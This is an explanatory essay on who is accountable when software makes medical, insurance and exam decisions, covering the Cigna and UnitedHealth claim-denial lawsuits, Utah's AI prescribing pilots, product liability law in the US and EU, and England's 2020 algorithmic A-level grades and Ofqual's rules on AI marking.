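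Cigna also compares PxDx with Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, which automatically rejects some claims with the wrong codes. ProPublica replies that Medicare's system rejects claims for coding errors, not on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden, in a letter signed by a doctor, that his test was "not medically necessary", which is a medical judgment.

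If the internal records are accurate, the doctors' oversight was ceremonial. They had the medical training to review a claim, but not the patient's records or the time to read them. A doctor who signs thousands of denial letters could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a list she did not write, although the patients have sued Cigna rather than its doctors.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

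Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, mainly because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. The court also found that three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, had never had a claim go through PxDx.

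The other patients could continue to argue that Cigna had broken its duty to them by letting software decide. Their plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors had done so, since they were the ones using PxDx. The court rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the court has not decided how Cigna's doctors worked.

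By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Both sides asked the judge to give the patients until October 29, 2026, to request a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna also faces a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

### Predicting how long a patient needs care

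UnitedHealth, another large insurer, is in a dispute over nH Predict, a different kind of tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of further care she will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

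Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, which is private insurance that Medicare pays for. His estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). In court, the company called the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise".

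A doctor who makes every final decision may still have little freedom to depart from the software's prediction. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, writes that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If he is right, giving reviewers more time would not have solved the problem, because they lacked the authority to disagree.

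The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the patients' account, but the rise alone doesn't show that the tool caused it or that the extra denials were wrong.

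The same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, had ruled on the lawsuit itself a year earlier. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) held that federal Medicare law overrode most of the patients' state-law claims. The claims for breach of contract and bad faith survived because UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court also excused the patients from finishing the insurer's appeals process before suing, because it found that doing so would have been futile.

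No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026, to ask for a class action and said the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In both lawsuits, the patients rely heavily on a promise in the insurer's documents that clinicians would decide, so an insurer that had made no such promise might be harder to sue.

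### Why appeals catch few mistakes

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those who appealed got the denial reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so news reports and social media posts are wrong to call the second figure a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The 0.2% figure may not be specific to nH Predict, since PBS reports that patients appealed the same share of more than 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021.

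Appeals were more common in Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that in 2023 these insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get before treating a patient. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Nobody appealed the other denials, about 2.8 million. If even a quarter of those would have been overturned on appeal, about 700,000 more requests should have been approved.

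Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to an internal document. Few patients will spend months disputing a bill for a few hundred dollars. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, wrote to Cigna about reversal rates of around 80% in prior authorization. She argued, ProPublica reported, that similar rates for PxDx would mean policyholders were paying for care their insurance should cover. The appeals alone can't show whether the rates are similar, because PxDx checks simpler claims.

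An appeal at least gives patients answerability, because somebody has to respond to their reasons. But it relies on patients, many of whom are ill, to find mistakes, and the doctor's signature on the first denial may convince them that it was correct.

### New laws and Medicare's own experiment

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), passed in 2024, took effect in January 2025. Insurers may still use software to review claims, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law applies to AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so it covers a simple system like PxDx whether or not that counts as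 AI. It also bars tools from relying solely on data about groups of patients, as critics often said nH Predict did.

However, federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage, as the UnitedHealth patients discovered, and also protects health plans that large employers fund themselves from state regulation. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end her coverage based on that prediction alone.

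Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization, but in January 2026 it started a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. A licensed clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it.

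Medicare pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save, adjusted for the quality of their work. Earning a share of the savings gives them a reason to want more refusals and to pay for as little clinician time as the rules allow. Savings alone will therefore be a poor measure of whether WISeR works. Better measures would be how often clinicians approve requests that the AI recommended refusing, and what happens to patients' health after a refusal.

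### What would count as evidence of a review

Requiring a clinician to decide does not by itself prevent one-second signatures. When Cigna's doctors were signing PxDx denials, California already allowed only a competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. SB 1120 adds a description of what the professional must consider, which should make bulk signatures harder to defend. But it sets no minimum review time, and a signature looks the same whether or not the doctor has read the record.

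A regulator could therefore ask for the computer logs, which can show how long a doctor had each case open, whether she opened the patient's records and how many denials she signed at once. Very short times are strong evidence that she didn't review the cases individually, but longer times are weaker evidence that she did, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. Requiring a minimum time could encourage doctors to do that, and would waste effort on claims whose only problem is a mistyped code.

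A regulator would learn more from logs if it also checked the decisions themselves. It could pick denials at random, including ones nobody appealed, and have independent clinicians review them with the full medical record. If the clinicians would have approved 20% of the claims, while the insurer's doctors approved almost none of those the software had marked for denial, the insurer's reviews were probably not catching mistakes. A low rate of disagreement with the software would not show this by itself, since the software might usually be right.

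The Minnesota court's order suggests what else to request. The court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how much money it expected to save, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. The order also covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the staff who made recommendations about care, going back to 2017, so that the patients can compare practices before and after nH Predict came into use. The court did not require the source code. The staff's targets may well be more useful than the code for judging whether doctors were free to disagree.

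Some of this evidence is easy to collect because insurers already have it. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, and ProPublica took its figures from those scorecards.

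## Utah's AI prescribers and liability when no doctor decides

Cigna's doctors signed decisions that software had effectively made. Utah is more open about handing decisions to software, and plans for doctors eventually to stop approving each one. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions. On October 5 the startup Nolla Health launched an AI that writes new prescriptions for acne.

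Prescribing normally requires a license, which software cannot hold, so both companies signed agreements with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can waive some state rules while a company tests a product. Each pilot lasts 12 months.

### Renewing a prescription

A patient who wants Doctronic to renew a prescription proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software sends her pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Complicated cases go to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

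Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to antidepressants and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

A prescription still carries a prescriber's name. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the doctor neither controls the decision nor takes professional blame for it. The name could lead a patient to think a doctor had considered her case, although Doctronic must tell her she is dealing with AI.

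Under the agreement, an injured patient can still sue Doctronic despite the waiver. The company also has to cover any claims against the state offices that approved the pilot.

### What the reviewing physicians found

Doctors were still approving every renewal in August 2026, seven months into the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate 97% of the time.

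Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician questioned about nine, and the second cleared about six of those. The 97% figure favors the AI, because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked renewals that the first might have wrongly approved. The AI may also have been too cautious, since physicians thought it should have renewed 31% of the prescriptions it declined.

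The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, but the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

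None of these figures shows how well doctors renew prescriptions without AI. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew them without clinical interaction with the patient. If that is true, a program that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than ordinary practice even if it makes some mistakes. A study would need to compare the two directly, ideally by tracking patients after a renewal.

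### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Without that reassessment, it argued, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

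The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

The officials' point about physician approval was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it won't apply once physicians stop approving renewals in advance. Most of the board's letter concerns safety, and evidence that the AI catches side effects as reliably as doctors do would answer much of it. But the board also called refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", and its members might want to keep that rule even if the evidence were good.

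### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's in one respect, because no doctor has already chosen the treatment. The company has made the task easier by restricting it. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app treats only adults, does not cover severe acne and prescribes only drugs applied to the skin. It can choose only from preapproved treatments.

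Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients check in weekly and that the app refers those who are not improving to a clinician. Both pilots reduce physicians' involvement in three stages.

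| Physician's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month |

The Nolla figures come from the company, as quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Other accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen, and ASCO AI in Oncology describes the final sample as weekly. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires a review of every case.

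In Nolla's first stage, two physicians independently approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the AI could not reach the third before late December 2026.

Agreement with physicians is a weaker test if they see the AI's choice first. Experiments on automation bias found that they may then accept it even when they would have chosen a different treatment. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations before the pilot, so the AI may pass easily. A better test would have physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

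The requirement of no serious adverse events is also less demanding than it looks. If none occur in *n* patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which for 500 patients is one in 170. Serious harm from an acne cream is probably much rarer, so Nolla would be likely to pass even if its AI made poor decisions. If none of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients had a serious adverse event, that could rule out rates above roughly one in 400. A rate near that limit would still harm many people if Doctronic renews blood thinners for large numbers of patients, as it hopes to.

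The state involved members of the medical board in planning this pilot, which should prevent a repeat of their complaint about Doctronic. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI counts as a medical device and, if so, whether it needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot began.

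Utah also made Nolla accept more legal risk than many software companies do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company from using its user terms to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. HeartWise, by contrast, could cite a license that left medical decisions to the clinic. But the ban on disclaimers only preserves a patient's existing rights, so she still has to show that the law makes Nolla responsible.

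### Screening eyes without a doctor

In April 2018, well before either pilot, the FDA allowed a company called IDx, now Digital Diagnostics, to sell software that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then recommends either referring her to an eye specialist or screening her again in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs.

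The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, tested the system with colleagues on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the others. Abràmoff has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should accept liability for its output when clinics use it as intended, and the company took out malpractice insurance. A clinic would still be responsible for using the system on the wrong patients or failing to act on its result.

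Accepting liability does not commit the company to paying every patient the system fails. In its trial, the system missed 13% of the people whose disease was serious enough that it should have been detected, and the FDA knew this when it authorized the system. A patient whose disease was missed might therefore have trouble showing that the system was defective. But she would know whom to sue, because the company has promised to accept liability and cannot argue that a doctor was supposed to catch the error.

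Patients can use the system where they already receive care, an advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. In a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, everyone offered an autonomous AI exam during a clinic visit completed it. Only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an exam, so for most participants the practical alternative to the AI was no exam.

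Yet American clinics have been slow to adopt autonomous screening. A 2023 study by Kevin Wu and colleagues found more than 10,000 insurance claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy over about five years, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Claims don't capture every use, and the number has probably grown since. Still, a maker's willingness to accept liability was evidently not enough to make the technology common. Clinics also have to buy a camera, train staff and get paid for the exam.

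### Suing over a defective product

A patient injured by an autonomous system has no doctor's decision to sue over, so product liability becomes more important. Unlike negligence, it depends on whether the product was defective, so a company can lose even if it took great care.

American courts generally recognize three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted copy of the software. A design defect affects every copy, and the patient often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. In practice, this test can be a lot like the one for negligence, since both depend on what the company could reasonably have done differently. The third kind of defect is inadequate instructions or warnings.

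Suppose an AI renews a drug that is dangerous with another medicine the patient takes, and she sues. If the software never collected information about her other medicines, she could point to an obvious flaw and a safer alternative. If it had the correct information and still approved the drug, she would have to explain what was wrong with a model that had handled thousands of similar cases correctly, which is much harder. Mello and Guha found that courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product.

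Removing the doctor also takes away one of the AI maker's legal defenses. Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what matters. An autonomous prescriber works without a doctor, so its maker may have to warn patients directly.

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello said that courts had not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do, but he was talking about AI in general.

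### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union answered some of these questions in advance with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which explicitly treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. The directive covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and the 1985 law it replaces still applies to older ones. Companies can also be liable for defects they introduce later through updates.

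A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive does not specify whether patients are entitled to expect an AI to be as safe as an average doctor, the best doctor or what its maker advertised, so judges will have to decide.

The bigger change is to what an injured person has to prove. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused her injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Rules like these would greatly help an American patient who cannot explain how a model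 reached its output.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and data loss. It would not help a patient whose only loss was an unpaid bill, like most of those suing Cigna. Companies can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict that defense. AI makers will probably use it often, since they cannot predict everything their models do.

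It is less clear how courts will treat bad advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a medical chatbot might argue that its answers are also just information. That argument looks weak for software that sends a prescription to a pharmacy, and weaker now that software counts as a product.

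EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9. If a country is late, a patient there cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it where possible. The European Commission has dropped a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI. European patients will therefore have a clearer claim against the maker of an AI than against a hospital that used it carelessly.

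### Who doctors and hospitals think should pay

American doctors want AI companies to bear similar responsibility, and they want protection for themselves. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organizations separate responsibilities for AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that doctors should not have to keep AI from harming patients when much of how it is built and used is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's legal losses. A vendor can use these clauses to pass the cost of its own mistakes to a clinic.

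In November the AMA turned this into requests for legislation, which are listed in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA wants federal and state laws that protect doctors from liability when AI injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires doctors to use a particular AI product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

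The AMA is a doctors' lobby asking for fewer lawsuits against doctors, but it is right on its main principle, that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Economists who study law have long made a similar argument about accidents, because a party that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The best-placed party is usually the company when a system is autonomous, but it may sometimes be the doctor when a tool advises her. Protecting her completely from liability would then give her less reason to check the tool's advice.

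A doctor's protection would depend on what "as intended" means. If a company's instructions require doctors to verify every output, a doctor who trusts one wrong answer has not used the product as intended and would lose her protection. Companies would have an incentive to write such instructions, and HeartWise's license shows how easily they can. A law would need a test for whether a busy doctor could realistically follow the instructions.

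Patients currently find it easier to sue doctors than software makers. If states protected doctors from lawsuits before changing the law on software, some injured patients would have nobody to sue. Requiring insurance would not fix this, because a liability insurer pays only when the company it insures is legally responsible.

Mandatory disclosure would help patients more directly. A patient suing over a missed diagnosis would want to know how often the AI missed that condition in people like her, and a hospital would want to know the same before buying the AI. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring their systems' performance, since hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI,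 and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Hospitals have a reason to want change because they often pay now. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff right now" between health systems and the leading AI labs. They disagree about who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said Utah was considering shared liability, and he saw Doctronic's decision to buy malpractice insurance as a sign that more technology companies might accept some liability.

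### Can an insured company be accountable?

An insured company can fairly easily replace a doctor as the source of compensation for injured patients. When a doctor is liable, her malpractice insurer usually pays, so the money comes from an insurance policy either way. But the company's policy has to be large enough, because a single software error can injure many people and the claims might bankrupt a startup. EU law already requires makers of medical devices to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size.

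Companies can also face sanctions. Utah can end Doctronic's pilot at any time and for any reason, which would bar the company from renewing prescriptions, just as a licensing board can bar a doctor from practicing. An insurer can raise the company's premium or refuse to renew its policy. These penalties may prevent more harm than punishing a doctor would, because a company can correct an error for every future patient with one update.

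But lawsuits and insurance work poorly for small harms. A patient whose AI-prescribed cream gives her a painful rash is unlikely to find a lawyer to take the case. Thousands of such rashes might cost the company nothing in court, and its insurer might never hear of them. The state is better placed to notice, since Doctronic has to send it monthly reports that include complaints and any harm the company learns about. Those reports will include the rashes only if patients realize the prescription caused them and tell someone.

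Explanation is the hardest part for a company to provide. Doctronic has to log every decision point in its system, so it should be able to tell a patient what she reported and which guideline the AI applied. Nolla's short list of treatments should make its choices easier to explain than those of an AI that can prescribe anything. Doctors' explanations are also imperfect, because people often give reasons for their decisions that were not the real ones.

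The company can read the AI's log, but that doesn't give the patient an explanation. Utah excused Doctronic's AI from a state telehealth rule on giving patients their medical records, although federal law may still entitle patients to them. Both companies let patients contact a physician, which helps someone who doubts a prescription before taking it. After an injury, a patient may want to ask why the software approved the drug and whether it will do the same to somebody else.

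A physician employed by the company could answer those questions even though she hadn't made the decision. She would need access to the log, permission to speak frankly and enough authority to get the software changed. The company's lawyers and insurer might well object to her speaking frankly, because anything she admitted could help the patient sue.

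## England's 2020 exam grades and the rules on AI marking

In August 2020, students in England received A-level grades that nobody could explain by pointing to their work. A levels are the exams that English students usually take at 18 to get into university. The government had canceled the exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, calculated grades with a statistical model, a fixed set of calculations much simpler than modern AI. The government abandoned the model four days after the results came out.

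### How the model set grades

Teachers predicted a grade for every student in each subject and ranked the students from best to worst. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) called the predictions implausibly high overall. They would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Research suggested that teachers were better at ranking students than at predicting grades, so for most classes the model used the rankings and ignored the predictions.

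For each subject at each school, the model calculated what share of students should get a particular grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in recent years. The model predicted that a share *q* of this year's class would reach it, based on how students nationally with similar exam results at 16 had done, and *p* is the same prediction for the school's earlier students. A stronger class than usual therefore raised the school's share. The factor *r* reduced this adjustment if some students had no earlier results on record. The model then assigned the grades in the order of the teacher's ranking. Finally, it moved some students near a grade boundary up or down to keep national results at the intended level.

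Suppose a school had 60 chemistry students over three years. None got an A* and three got an A. This year's class of 20 is just like the earlier ones, except that Maya, whose results at 16 were in the top tenth nationally, has replaced a student from the fifth tenth. In an example Ofqual published, 36.1% of students in the top tenth got an A* and 78.6% got at least an A. In the fifth tenth, the figures were 0.5% and 6.7%. If everyone's earlier results are on record, *r* is 1.

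| Grade | School's past share | Share with Maya in the class | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1.8% | 0.36, rounded to 0 |
| A or better | 5% | 8.6% | 1.72, rounded to 2 |

Maya's excellent results add about a third of an A* to the class, which rounds down to zero. She gets an A even if her teacher ranked her first and predicted an A*. Her results also add a second A to the class, which goes to the student ranked below her. Only the final national adjustment could give Maya an A*.

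The model gave more weight to teachers' predictions when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, because a few past results are a poor guide to how a small class will do. For the smallest classes, it used the predictions alone. The predictions were generous, so students in small classes tended to get better grades. Private schools have many small classes, which probably helps explain why their share of As and A*s rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at non-selective state schools.

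The model lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level predictions and raised about 2%. Ofqual emphasized that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the prediction, but a student can lose her university place over a single grade.

### Four days in August

Scotland had dropped a similar model two days before England's results came out on August 13. English students protested outside the Department for Education and in Parliament Square, and some chanted obscenities about the algorithm. Only schools could appeal, not the students themselves, and mainly on the grounds that someone had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake. Nobody could appeal against a teacher's ranking. The government had promised at the last minute that mock exam results would count as grounds for an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on August 15 and withdrew them within hours.

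On August 17 the government gave in. Students received the higher of their teacher's prediction and the model's grade, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). National results were therefore at least as high as the predictions that Ofqual had found implausible.

Ofqual's chief regulator resigned within days, and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education lost his job. The education secretary, who had told Ofqual to keep grades in line with previous years, stayed in his post for another year. Some senior people were held accountable, though perhaps the wrong ones, but this gave no individual student an explanation of her grade.

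### Three objections to the model

Many students thought their grades were wrong. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding very small classes. The test overstated the model's accuracy because Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019 and instead ranked students by the marks they had earned in the exams.

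Ordinary marking also makes mistakes. In 2018 Ofqual estimated that the chance of a student getting the grade a senior examiner would have given ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature. Ofqual argued that the 2020 model's accuracy was broadly comparable to the consistency of marking. Even if that is right, an examiner's mistakes can affect any student, whereas the model was bound to underrate exceptional students at schools with poor results. Ofqual checked for bias between groups, such as boys and girls or richer and poorer students, and found no evidence of it, but a model can be fair to a group on average and still be unfair to individual students in it.

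Students also objected to being judged by other people's results. The complaint would be reasonable even if the model had predicted every grade perfectly, because a student cannot change how her school did in 2018. An exam mark may be wrong, but it is at least for something she wrote. Ofqual also uses national statistics to set grade boundaries in normal years, but each student's grade then depends on her own marks.

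The remaining complaint was that no one could explain or reconsider a grade. Maya's teacher could explain why she ranked first but had no control over how many A*s the school received. Ofqual, which could explain the formula, knew nothing about her chemistry. An exam board could not re-mark her work because there was no exam paper.

### Why students preferred inflated grades

Teachers' grades were usually higher than the model's, which gave students a reason to prefer them regardless of who or what did the grading. So although people accepted teachers' grades that Ofqual had good reason to think were too high, this does not show that they cared more about having a human judge than about accuracy. The few students who got higher grades from the model kept them, and there was no campaign to replace those grades with a teacher's judgment, even though a principled objection to grading by algorithm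 would have applied to them as well.

Later results help separate the two explanations. In 2021 teachers set the grades without a model, and the share of As and A*s rose to about 44%. Exams returned in 2022, and by 2023 the share was back to about 27%. Students in 2023 got much lower grades than students in 2021, but there was no revolt like the one in 2020. They had more warning, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that people will accept disappointing grades if the grades come from their own work and they can ask for a review. Greater accuracy alone would probably not have made the 2020 model acceptable.

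### Why Ofqual bars AI as the only marker

In September 2023 Ofqual told exam boards that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. It explained in a policy paper (Ofqual, 2024) that the rules require human judgment in marking, and that AI could introduce bias, inaccuracy and marks that no one can explain. Ofqual updated the paper in July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

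The requirement for human judgment comes partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes. AI could not meet this definition however much it improved. Objections about bias and inaccuracy, by contrast, depend on how well AI performs. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", which implies that it might be one day. Ofqual is also concerned that unreliable explanations would make it harder for students to challenge their marks.

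Ofqual lets computers mark alone when human experts have fixed the marking rules in advance, because it does not count such systems as AI. The experts exercise their judgment when they write the rules. The 2020 model was also a fixed set of rules, so a ban on AI would probably not have stopped it.

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, is more open to AI than the rule. It accepts principled arguments for automated marking with the right safeguards, but finds no general case for it on current evidence. Experts can fully interpret older engines that score features such as vocabulary, and these engines always give the same answer the same mark. Language models may give the same answer different marks, and methods for explaining those marks can mislead. A regulator that insisted on explanations might therefore have to choose a less accurate engine.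 The paper's examples of leading models include BERT, which dates from 2018, so its description of what AI can do was already out of date when it was published.

The industry wants Ofqual to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that exam boards already use double marking and moderation because human markers are inconsistent. It cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and referred uncertain cases to people. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two human markers would have agreed on the same answers.

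### Agreement between markers

In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner tested nine scoring engines on eight sets of school essays. Most engines agreed with human markers about as closely as the humans agreed with each other. General-purpose chatbots have done less well on university essays. A study reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) found that they usually gave higher marks than people and did not reliably match human judgment.

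Agreeing with a human marker as closely as another human does is an easier test for a machine than it sounds. Suppose that each marker's score is the essay's true quality plus some random error, and that two markers' scores have a correlation of 0.64. A perfect machine's scores would have a correlation of 0.8 with either marker's, the square root of 0.64, because only the human's score would contain error. A machine that only reaches 0.64 is therefore about as unreliable as one human marker, which may be good enough, since many exams use only one.

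A machine's marks can also agree closely with human marks for bad reasons. A machine trained on human scores can learn the markers' prejudices along with their standards. It may also give higher marks for features that usually accompany good writing, such as length and rare words. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built a program that produced meaningless essays full of long words, and commercial engines gave them high scores, though no human reader would have been fooled. Williamson argues that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that a mark is valid.

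### Automated scoring in Texas

Texas uses an automated engine to score written answers in STAAR, its statewide school tests. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state trained the engine on 3,000 answers that people had already scored. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year.

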